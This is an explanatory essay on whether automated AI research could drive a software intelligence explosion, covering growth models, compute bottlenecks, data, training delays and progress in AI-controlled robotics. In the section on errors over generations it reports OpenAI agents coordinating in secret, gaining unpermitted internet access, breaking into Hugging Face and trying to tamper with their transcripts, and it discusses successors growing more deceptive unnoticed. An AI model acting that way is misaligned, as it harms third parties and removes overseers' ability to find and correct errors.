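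The actual gain seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point over those 16 points. Kwa's estimate of 2.5-fold would give only about 6%. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the whole period.

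These are averages, and the gain per point is probably rising. A model that can almost complete a research task may save little time, while a slightly better one that completes it can save days. The newest models could therefore be closer to the threshold than the average suggests, and Chan and colleagues think they probably are. The calculation also leaves out growth in compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes feedback from other research sectors and from economic growth. In one of its simulations, fully automating software research and automating only 5% elsewhere led to divergence within six years.

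Crossing the threshold once doesn't guarantee that the acceleration will last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, total compute use falls by slightly less than half, and further gains in that process hardly matter. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short-lived acceleration a growth spurt. Some processes also have little room to improve. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

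*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement that the standard model combines. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute on tasks it has already mastered. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher in the world, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Some tasks require a more capable researcher and can't be done by any number of weaker ones.

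If only efficiency improved, the company would have ever more AI workers for the same tasks, and the tasks that only people could do would hold everything up. If only capability improved, a fixed number of AI workers would have to spread themselves over more and more tasks. Tadepalli therefore finds that a self-sustaining acceleration requires sufficient returns on both. In simplified form, the two conditions are:

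efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here η is how quickly efficiency rises as AI technology advances, and μ is how quickly the human-only share of tasks shrinks. σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one kind of research work can make up for less of another. If η is 1, the first condition becomes the familiar λ/β > 1.

In this model, the human share of research keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Research can still accelerate indefinitely if that share shrinks fast enough. If people still had to do 10% of the tasks, research could become at most ten times as productive under Amdahl's law, which corresponds to a σ of zero, however fast AI did the rest. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the maximum is about 370 times, because extra AI work can partly compensate for the shortage of human work. The company would still need enough AI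 labour to get near that maximum.

Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are above the threshold, but the intervals are wide. When Tadepalli ran the model many times with values drawn from the plausible ranges, the acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the runs. This is the chance that AI labour could replace human labour fast enough, and it doesn't include the risk that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would stop the process.

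The capability estimate depends on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes 50% of the time. Ord cautions that a time horizon can grow without limit if a system becomes perfectly reliable at a narrow range of tasks, even if it still lacks creativity or the ability to learn continually. Tadepalli's figure of 3.45 could therefore be too high if the tasks that people still do require creativity or continual learning.

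Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs, and its rate of progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten. AI companies could narrow that range considerably by publishing how much compute they used to train their recent models.

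## What could stop the research loop

A company with millions of AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments, data to train on and time for training runs. The standard growth model assumes none of these runs short.

### Ten times the researchers, the same chips

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough compute for 100 experiments a month. It then adds 900 AI researchers who are just as good, but adds no compute for experiments. Each researcher now has enough compute for a tenth of an experiment a month, down from one.

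Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Compute and labour are substitutes if the 1,000 researchers can learn far more from the same chips, for example by designing smaller experiments and stopping hopeless ones early. They are complements if researchers can't tell whether an idea works without a test that uses a lot of compute, in which case most of the 1,000 would spend the month waiting for chips.

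The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Tadepalli used σ for different kinds of research work, but here it applies to compute and labour. If the two inputs have equal weight, the usual formula is:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is the compute for experiments and L is labour, both measured as multiples of their starting levels. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed.

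| Increase in labour | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 100 times | 6 times | 10 times | 35 times |
| 1 million times | 24 times | 1,000 times | 320,000 times |

The value of σ makes a modest difference if labour increases tenfold, but it matters more than almost anything else if labour increases a millionfold.

When σ is 0.83, research effort can never exceed 32 times its starting level. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this value and finds that unlimited superintelligent AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. A decade of progress would then take four months, so progress could accelerate dramatically even with a real compute bottleneck. It would later slow down, because research effort would stop growing while ideas kept getting harder to find.

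### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, using 27 company-years of data. In their model, σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. It is higher for companies that can easily replace people with compute, because they buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages.

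One of the two versions of the analysis counts raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the decade. Companies increased their compute per employee proportionally more than its relative price fell, which gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. On this measure, compute and labour are strong substitutes.

The other analysis counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If research compute and the largest training run both grow a thousandfold, the company can afford no more of these experiments than before. Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as people do when they can't replace something that is getting more expensive. This analysis gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't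 allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The same spending therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether an experiment of a given size stays informative as the largest models grow. If σ is above 1, the condition for acceleration is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that software progress can accelerate indefinitely only if each discovery makes the next one easier. They consider this fairly implausible, partly because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

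The near-frontier estimate has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a ratio from a news report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The raw-compute estimate has better data, but accounting for the size of training runs changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if the raw-compute estimate described research correctly.

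More efficient software might also get around the bottleneck. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then grow together, so it doesn't matter if they are complements. But Chan and colleagues point out that better algorithms make full-size training more efficient by the same proportion, so the ratio of research to training doesn't improve. A company could respond by experimenting at a fixed scale for a while and then training a larger model, but this would work only if what it learned on small models held for large ones.

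### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives the right answer, a company can run 1,000 useful tests with the compute for one full-size run. But a fixed advantage like this raises the number of experiments only once and doesn't change whether progress accelerates. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to keep easing the compute bottleneck.

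Researchers can already extrapolate some trends well, such as the fall in pretraining loss over many orders of magnitude of compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes similar "scaling laws" that researchers found in many other areas. It also reports that small-scale experiments led to discrepancies between major scaling studies, and that a survey of the literature found scaling laws built from small models to be unreliable.

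Predicting whether a new idea will help a large model is harder. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, warn that some innovations look modest in small models and become transformative only in large ones. Researchers who tested such an idea only in small models might discard it. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports roughly that pattern from research at the University of Chicago, where the improvements that helped most at scale also took the most compute to find and validate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that a few of these changes may account for much of the measured efficiency gain.

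AI labour might still help. Suppose an idea saves 2% of the compute in a tiny model, 4% in one ten times larger and 8% in one ten times larger again. A researcher who tested only the tiny model would probably drop the idea without learning that the savings grow with size. A company with millions of AI researchers could test every idea at several sizes, but it would have to guess whether a trend continued well beyond them.

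An AI company could test this directly, because it already knows how dozens of unpublished changes affected its largest models. It could hide those results from AI agents and ask them to predict the results from small experiments, giving some teams ten times as many agents and others ten times as much compute. If extra agents improved the predictions about as much as extra compute did, σ would probably be high. If only extra compute helped, compute would be a real bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill also regard experiments as the best source of new evidence on a software intelligence explosion.

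### Better data or better designs

Patel's evidence that AI can automate the improvement of training data is his study with Jerry Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published method for building and training a model and one public dataset. The methods range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and more carefully filtered.

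Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of these methods and datasets, then tested them on ten relatively easy benchmarks. In their largest runs, which used 10¹⁹ operations, the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the 2025 methods cut it 3.7-fold. Together, the newest method and data improved efficiency about 15-fold in total. This works out to 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual estimate of threefold.

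The models' small size is the main reason for caution. GPT-4's training took about two million times as much compute as the largest runs in the study. Small models can store little, so bad text does them more harm, while large ones may benefit from a bigger dataset even if its average quality is lower. Many design improvements are also meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, so they help little in small runs. Design improvements could therefore matter much more at the frontier than they did in the study.

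The study is more useful for judging whether AI could do this kind of work. Researchers can test a new data filter by training one small model with it and another without it, then comparing their scores. Ryan Greenblatt noted that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find this way.

But there is a limit to how much filtering can help. Most of the datasets in the study are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. AI companies already train on text written by models, but Patel and Han didn't test how well this synthetic data can replace internet data.

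### Which data AI can make for itself

A model can produce reliable training data when something else can check its work. In programming, a model can attempt the same problem a thousand times and then train on the attempts that pass an automatic test. In AI research, the training loss can serve as a similar check.

The tasks on which models practise could also be better. Lambert writes that many of the reinforcement learning environments AI companies buy are of remarkably low quality, but that the leading companies benefit from them anyway. He thinks many of the environments' faults are clearly fixable.

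Biology is harder because it depends on physical experiments. A model could write many plausible accounts of how a new drug affects liver cells, but it couldn't learn from them whether the drug kills the cells. Someone has to grow the cells, add the drug, wait, and repeat the test because results vary. AI could choose better experiments, and a good simulator might replace some of them, but its designers would need real measurements to check its accuracy. Robots also need data from the physical world.

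A shortage of biological data wouldn't necessarily slow AI research, because AI researchers don't need to understand biology. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI training, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones improved at closer to their old pace. A lack of data is a weaker objection to premise 3 than to the expectation that accelerated research will soon produce AI that is good at everything.

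### One slow task

If people still do 10% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to tenfold, but that limit rises as their share shrinks. If AI took over half of the remaining human work every year, the limit would rise to 20 times after one year, 40 after two and 80 after three.

Research accelerates only if this limit rises faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose keeping the same pace takes 1.5 times as much effort each year. If the human share of the work fell from 10% to 5% in a year, the limit would double, so research could speed up. If the share fell only to 8%, the limit would rise 1.25-fold, and research already running at its limit would slow down even though AI's share of the work had grown from 90% to 92%.

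Davidson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a whole economy. In their model, progress in one area of research makes other areas more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software. Economic growth also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A few tasks that resist automation need not prevent this, provided that automation advances fast enough. The model doesn't show that it will, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

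Tadepalli's estimate, based on the time skilled people needed for 96 of METR's test tasks, gives some idea of the current speed of automation. If research work has a similar mix of short and long tasks, each doubling of the task length that AI can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Since 2023, that length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software, so with fixed compute a doubling would take a little over nine months. In that time, the human share of the work would fall from 10% to 4%, which is fast enough in the example above.

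This estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder. Choosing which question to study might take a good researcher only an afternoon, yet it may be among the last tasks AI takes over. Even without this problem, the estimate would be very uncertain. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling would automate only about 30% of the remaining work.

In the September debate that Patel hosted, John Schulman described a cycle in which a new model amazes people but starts to seem dumb after a month or so. Research then gets held up wherever the model has poor judgement or can't check its own work well enough. Each new model catches up with people in some of these areas, and Schulman finds it hard to predict how many more times the cycle will repeat.

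### Faster engineering, similar models

Lambert thinks coming up with good ideas will be the slow task. In October 2026, he wrote that AI researchers who expect AI to surpass them soon are noticing a huge improvement in its engineering. He agrees about the engineering. Developers can easily measure how many tokens each chip processes per second during training, or how much it costs to answer a question, so agents can work directly on improving these numbers. He expects that within a few years they will bring inference close to the maximum that chips can deliver. Larger gains would then require designing chips and models together, which takes longer.

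Lambert thinks it is reasonable to predict that AI will automate much pretraining research within two to three years, at least the work on network designs and data selection. But he means research on the current class of models, which he expects to become much cheaper but not fundamentally different. Good ideas would become more valuable, because anyone could have them built and tested quickly. He expects much of the near-term progress to come from running existing tools with more compute, rather than from models getting dramatically better at research.

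In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic sees less need for new ideas. He says that AI researchers mostly take a working system, enlarge some part of it, find out what breaks and fix it, and that ideas as important as the transformer are rare. Clark agrees that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but he thinks relatively uncreative systems could still improve themselves, though more slowly.

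Clark's reply depends on a growing supply of compute, because the method he describes begins by making something bigger. His reply is a good reason to expect uncreative AI to speed up progress while the industry keeps buying chips. In a software intelligence explosion, compute stays roughly fixed, so researchers would depend more on the new ideas that Lambert expects to be scarce.

### Training runs that take months

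Chan and colleagues report that training a frontier model can take three months or more. Adding researchers doesn't by itself shorten a training run, because each update to the weights starts from the result of the previous one. If every improvement required a new run that long, the loop could repeat at most four times a year.

Companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining, as Cursor does with its coding agent about every five hours. Patel and Han point out that many of the gains in AI over the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining.

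By spring 2026, AI agents could do part of this later training, but not as well as people. Clark cites PostTrainBench, a test in which agents try to improve small open models on a set of benchmarks. Models trained by the best agents averaged 25% to 28%, while the versions trained by the models' own developers scored 51%. Nobody knows how much a single model can be repeatedly improved before its developer has to pretrain a new one.

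More efficient training could also reduce the delay. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues that efficiency gains could make both experiments and training runs progressively shorter. If training became 16 times as efficient, a company could train a model as good as today's best in under six days instead of 90. It could also spend the full 90 days and get a model equivalent to one trained with 16 times as much compute, or spend about 22 days and get the equivalent of four times as much. So a company that wants faster generations has to accept a smaller improvement in each one.

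Experiments can also delay research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that more researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. The usual growth models assume they always can. But if a project needs 20 experiments that each take a week and depend on the previous result, it takes 20 weeks with either ten researchers or ten million. Epoch AI still expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion, but probably later than those models predict.

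### Errors that build up over generations

If each AI system helps build the next, mistakes can carry over too. Clark illustrates this with alignment techniques, which developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. If a technique is 99.9% accurate in each generation, its accuracy after n generations is:

accuracy = 0.999ⁿ

It would be about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. How soon this matters depends on the length of a generation. 500 generations would take 125 years at three months each, but about 15 weeks at Cursor's five hours.

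The formula assumes that every generation has the same small chance of error, that this chance doesn't depend on earlier errors, and that nobody corrects mistakes. If each generation repaired even 1% of the errors it inherited, accuracy would level off at about 91%, because repairs would then balance new errors.

Errors in one generation could also make errors in the next more likely. A system that has become slightly careless about honesty might train its successor more carelessly, or fail to notice a fault they share. If each generation's error rate were 1.01 times the previous one's, accuracy would fall to about 60% after about 180 generations and to almost zero by the 500th.

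Some errors are much easier to correct than others. Performance tests would probably catch a new version of the AI that writes worse code, but they could miss one that has become more deceptive. Accumulated errors are therefore more likely to make AI less trustworthy than to stop it from becoming more capable.

Chan and colleagues describe an incident that shows how correction could fail. OpenAI had given about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation, but the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions, which people would have needed to find out what went wrong.

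## From better AI to capable robots

An AI agent that changes some training code can run it on a computer and read the score. A robotics researcher who changes how a robot folds shirts has to wait for the robot to fold one, judge the result, and crumple the shirt for the next attempt. According to Premise 4, automated research will still lead to capable robots. This could happen if AI takes over the robotics engineer's job and trains machines that move well, or if general models become good at controlling robots because they are getting better at nearly everything.

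Writers on very advanced AI often skip the step from better AI to capable robots. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), for example, leaves predictions about general robotics out of its account of progress beyond human-level AI. Robotics experiments provide better evidence, and many of the most useful ones date from 2026.

### Perception, planning, dexterity and recovery

A robot folding a basket of clothes it has never seen needs perception to tell which lump of fabric is a sleeve, planning to choose the order of the folds, and dexterity to pinch one layer of cloth without grabbing the layer beneath. It also needs to recover from errors, for example by noticing that it has picked up two shirts and putting one back.

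In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution, which has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People see and grasp objects without conscious effort, so they can't give a programmer the rules for doing it.

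GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, shows a similar pattern. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot on the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. The paper compares it with 40 policies trained on robot data. A policy is the part of a robot's software that turns what it senses into its next movement. Astra succeeded 40% of the time on a task that involved solving an equation, while none of the trained policies ever succeeded. It built a tower of blocks in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best trained policy. In one attempt, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

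Moravec's paradox explains why people can't program these skills by hand. Robots can still learn them, so Premise 4 depends largely on whether AI can do the engineering that makes this learning work.

### Rewards and simulators written by AI

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores what a robot does. If an engineer rewards a simulated robot dog only for moving forward quickly, it may learn to hurl itself forward and fall over. The engineer then adds a penalty for falling, retrains the dog and looks for the next problem.

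Eureka, a 2023 system from Nvidia and several universities, automated this cycle. GPT-4 read the simulator's code, wrote several reward functions and revised them based on how well the resulting policies performed. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. People still supplied the simulator, the description of each task and the measure of success.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) describes tests that gave newer models more of the work. The models had four hours and a graphics chip to train policies for simulated legged robots, and they chose the rewards, the practice environment and the network design themselves. Newer models generally trained better policies. On simpler control problems, however, nearly all the models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote the control program directly. No model got the simulated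 humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position by any method.

Success in simulation can also depend on information a real robot lacks. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), a coding agent scored 84.9% on a set of kitchen-style tasks called LIBERO, but it had privileged access to the simulator's state. Berman and colleagues tested models on tasks adapted from LIBERO. The models received camera images and force readings but no object coordinates, and they had to choose each arm movement. They completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks.

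In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) say that rewards written as code are impractical for general robot learning, partly because a simulator can report the exact position of a sleeve but measuring it in a real room requires special equipment. They add that the model writing the reward still needs a reliable way to tell whether the robot succeeded.

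AI can help build the simulators too. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey by Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), describes one system that generates indoor scenes for simulation from a written description. In another, agents developed skills in simulation and kept a change only if further simulated tests supported it. Using those skills raised task completion on a real robot arm from 27.5% to 78.75%. Simulation can therefore replace some physical practice, although somebody still has to check the result on a real machine.

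### Practice in a learned world model

A world model is a neural network that predicts, often as video, what will happen if the robot makes a particular movement. The network learns from recordings how cotton bends, so engineers don't have to program it. The robot can then practise folding inside the network's predictions without wearing out a gripper or waiting for someone to crumple the shirt again.

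Ghasemipour and colleagues cite work showing that their training method, described below, also succeeds inside simulators built on video models. A related design, the world-action model, predicts video and the robot's movements together. One such model, OpenWAM-α, succeeded 59% of the time on the RoboDojo benchmark's tic-tac-toe task, where Astra never succeeded, but its average success rate across the benchmark was only 12%.

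This approach suits automated AI research unusually well because researchers can score a world model by how closely it predicts recordings it hasn't seen, much as they score a language model on unseen text. But a low average error may hide the mistakes that matter most. A model could predict nearly every pixel of a kitchen correctly and still be wrong about whether the robot's fingertips were gripping the cloth. If it wrongly predicted that sleeves straighten whenever a gripper comes near, the robot would learn to move its gripper near them instead of pulling them straight.

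People therefore supply the recordings and the real-world tests. Ordinary video is plentiful, but a video of someone folding a shirt doesn't include the forces they used or the commands that would make a robot do the same. Dong and colleagues propose using a robot's real experience to correct its virtual environment, which would let the robot collect some of the missing data itself.

### General models at the controls

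A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and directly outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it on demonstrations, many of which people record by operating robots remotely. These demonstrations are the main human contribution and are expensive to collect.

General models are now competitive without training for the particular tasks. Astra's average success rate on RoboDojo was only 22.5%, but the best of the 40 trained policies scored 19.3%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% with the same controls, so the improvement came from the model. According to Dong and colleagues, Astra's score rose to 81.9% in a test that allowed up to ten times as many steps, which gave it time to notice failed movements and try again.

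Astra also does well on tasks that depend on memory. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), it succeeded in 737 of 800 simulated attempts, or 92.1%. The best trained policy on the public leaderboard had achieved 60.8%. However, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found Astra unreliable at turning objects within a robot hand and at some kinds of walking.

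Astra can control real robot arms well on some tasks when it has good tools and enough time. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026), it could write and run programs, request camera images and measure distances, with up to two hours for each attempt. It built a six-block tower from a picture in nine of ten attempts, turned six dice to a requested number in all ten, and hit a target with a thrown object in nine of ten. In RoboDojo, Astra almost always failed at towers. The tasks weren't the same, but the difference in results suggests that tools and time matter a great deal.

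*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models by having each control a real two-armed robot on six tasks. Each model had 20 attempts per task, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The best models' scores averaged 45% to 48%, with credit for partial progress, and they rarely completed a whole task. Five models could stack bowls in at least 70% of attempts, but none could stand two bottles upright, partly because the bottles were near the limit of the robot's reach.

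The best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. This is evidence of rapid progress, but the trend can't continue for long on this test, because a score of 48% can double only once. Astra also graded the attempts from video, including its own.

General models are far too slow for some jobs. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, while the models they tested made 0.2 to 0.4. So a faster policy has to control the joints while the general model gives it instructions.

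People also build the connection between model and robot. In these tests, engineers installed the cameras, wrote the software that converts a hand position into joint angles, and limited how far the arms could move. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports that coding models also performed worse without human-designed components, though better supporting software narrowed the difference. When Zhang and colleagues tried Astra on real arms, its unsafe commands damaged equipment.

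Dong and colleagues note that outsiders don't know whether Astra's training included robot data or a stage devoted to robotics, so the source of its ability is unclear. If the skill came from general training, further progress in AI should bring better robots with little extra robotics work. If OpenAI collected robot data to teach Astra this skill, people did much of the robotics engineering before the tests began.

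### Robots that improve from their own practice

RoboCat, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, was an early attempt at a robot that produced its own training data. People demonstrated a new task 100 to 1,000 times, and a version of the model practised it. DeepMind then added the practice attempts to the data for training the next version.

Ghasemipour and colleagues removed more of the human work. They first trained a model on human demonstrations to do two things: choose the next movement and predict how many steps remained before the task was done. The second prediction then supplied the reward for practice:

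reward = predicted steps remaining before a movement − predicted steps remaining after it

If the prediction falls from 40 steps to 37, the reward is 3. If the robot then drops the object and the prediction rises to 60, the reward is −23. When the prediction gets close to zero, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it.

About 20 hours of practice raised the success rate of real robots pushing blocks around a table from roughly 63% to 88%, while adding only about 3% to the number of recorded attempts. One person could watch all three or four robots, and only had to put back fallen blocks and shuffle them occasionally. The researchers then replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which spins if pushed in the wrong place. In eight hours, two robots improved from 63% to 85% by learning to push it at the middle or the tips. The robots had no demonstrations with bananas, but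 the original model had learned from a large set of human demonstrations with blocks.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence applied practice to more useful work in *π\*0.6*. Their model learned from demonstrations, from its own attempts and from experts who took over when it made a mistake. A second network estimated how much longer the task would take, and the researchers used these estimates to label each movement as better or worse than expected. The robot's model trained on both kinds of movement and was then set to produce the better kind. This more than doubled the work the robot completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks, and roughly halved its failures. It made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. However, the starting model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours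 of demonstrations, and people labelled the outcome of each practice attempt.

Neither experiment automated the robotics research itself. The closest test of that is *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system in which coding agents read papers, propose training methods, change the code and try the results on real robot arms. The work had two stages. In the first, agents used human feedback to build the safety limits, a program to judge success and a routine for resetting the objects. People provided a few minutes of examples of success and failure. In the second, the agents improved the robots' policies without human help.

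They reached 99% success on tasks such as inserting pins into small holes and cutting a zip tie. Each success could include up to eight tries, though. If the tries were independent and each worked with probability p, reaching 99% would require:

1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.99, so p ≈ 0.44

If the tries were independent, a policy that worked less than half the time on each one could therefore reach 99% within eight tries. They weren't independent, since the robot could respond to a failure, and Xiao and colleagues argue that recovery is part of the skill. Still, 99% within eight tries would be far from good enough for a robot handling glass.

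Three coding agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two of them failed with the real block. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for this task from about five hours to two. The speedup was less than eightfold partly because the agents spent more time reading each other's work while robots stood idle.

ENPIRE is good evidence that AI can automate a narrow part of robotics research. It is not a self-sustaining loop, because a robot that is better at inserting pins doesn't make the coding agents better researchers. Dong and colleagues find that only a few of the systems they reviewed improve their own improvement process.

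### A robot dog, with and without Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each team to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Both teams had to connect a computer to the dog, read its sensors, write a program to steer it, track its position, detect the ball and finally have the dog retrieve it on its own.

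Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the hardware, where misleading advice online led the team without Claude to give up on the easiest method. The team without Claude was faster at some tasks, including tracking the robot dog's position. Neither team got the robot dog to retrieve the ball by itself. The experiment had only two teams and lasted a single day, so it can't show precisely how much Claude helps.

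Less than a year later, Claude could do much of the work alone. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the programming tasks, while a researcher plugged in the laptop, approved its commands and told it when to start the next task. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took under 10 minutes in total, while the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the team without it took 361. Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the dog behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the whole task.

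The result fits Moravec's paradox. Within a year, AI automated the part of the job involving documentation and code, leaving the problem of nudging a ball. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, which supports the idea that some robot skill comes with general progress.

Dario Amodei relied on this kind of generalisation in the February 2026 interview. Patel pointed out that people can learn to operate existing robots by remote control, while AI models couldn't do so productively. He asked whether AI that learned like a person would solve robotics immediately. Amodei replied that robotics didn't depend on human-like learning. He said models might generalise from video games, simulated robots or controlling a computer screen, or might learn to use a new robot within their context. He expected them to surpass people at both designing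 and controlling robots. He said to "maybe tack on another year or two" after the "country of geniuses" for robotics to be revolutionised.

Results since then support Amodei's view that there is more than one route to capable robots. Astra controls robots while its own weights stay fixed, so robots can reach at least a modest level of skill without continual learning. His estimate of one or two years is much harder to support, because nobody knows how long dexterity will lag behind the other skills.

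### The missing data and the missing sense of touch

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of *ENPIRE*, wrote in 2025 of a "100,000-year data gap" between robots and large language models. A person would need about that long to read the text used to train such a model. The tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations behind Physical Intelligence's model amount to only a few years. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. A fleet of 100,000 robots working around the clock would record 100,000 years of experience in one year, though much of it would be repetitive.

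Simulation and video could provide some of the data sooner. Goldberg accepts that simulation has worked well for teaching robots to walk and do acrobatics, but says it has worked much less well for teaching them to handle objects. Video shows plenty of people handling objects, but it doesn't record the forces involved.

Better learning methods may be a stronger reply, because they reduce how much data a robot needs. In one of Ghasemipour and colleagues' simulated comparisons, eight times as many demonstrations raised the success rate from 45% to 60%, while adding 10% more robot time, spent on practice, raised it from 45% to 75%. Automated researchers could look for more such improvements and test many of them in simulation. The size of the data gap would then depend on the learning method, and Goldberg's comparison with today's language models could greatly overstate how much data robots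 need.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot company iRobot, made a different objection in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Human hands contain about 17,000 touch sensors, and people rely on them to notice a slipping glass or separate two sheets of paper. Companies that train robots on video of people working leave out this information, and more video wouldn't supply it. Engineers have spent decades developing ways to record sound and images, but they have no comparable tradition for touch.

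Leet and colleagues' bowl-stacking task shows how a lack of touch causes trouble. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it had caught one or closed on nothing. Weaker models often let go of a bowl they were already holding, while stronger models lifted the gripper and looked to see whether the bowl came with it. Vision and planning made up for the missing touch, but the check required an extra movement and would come too late to keep a gripper from cracking an egg.

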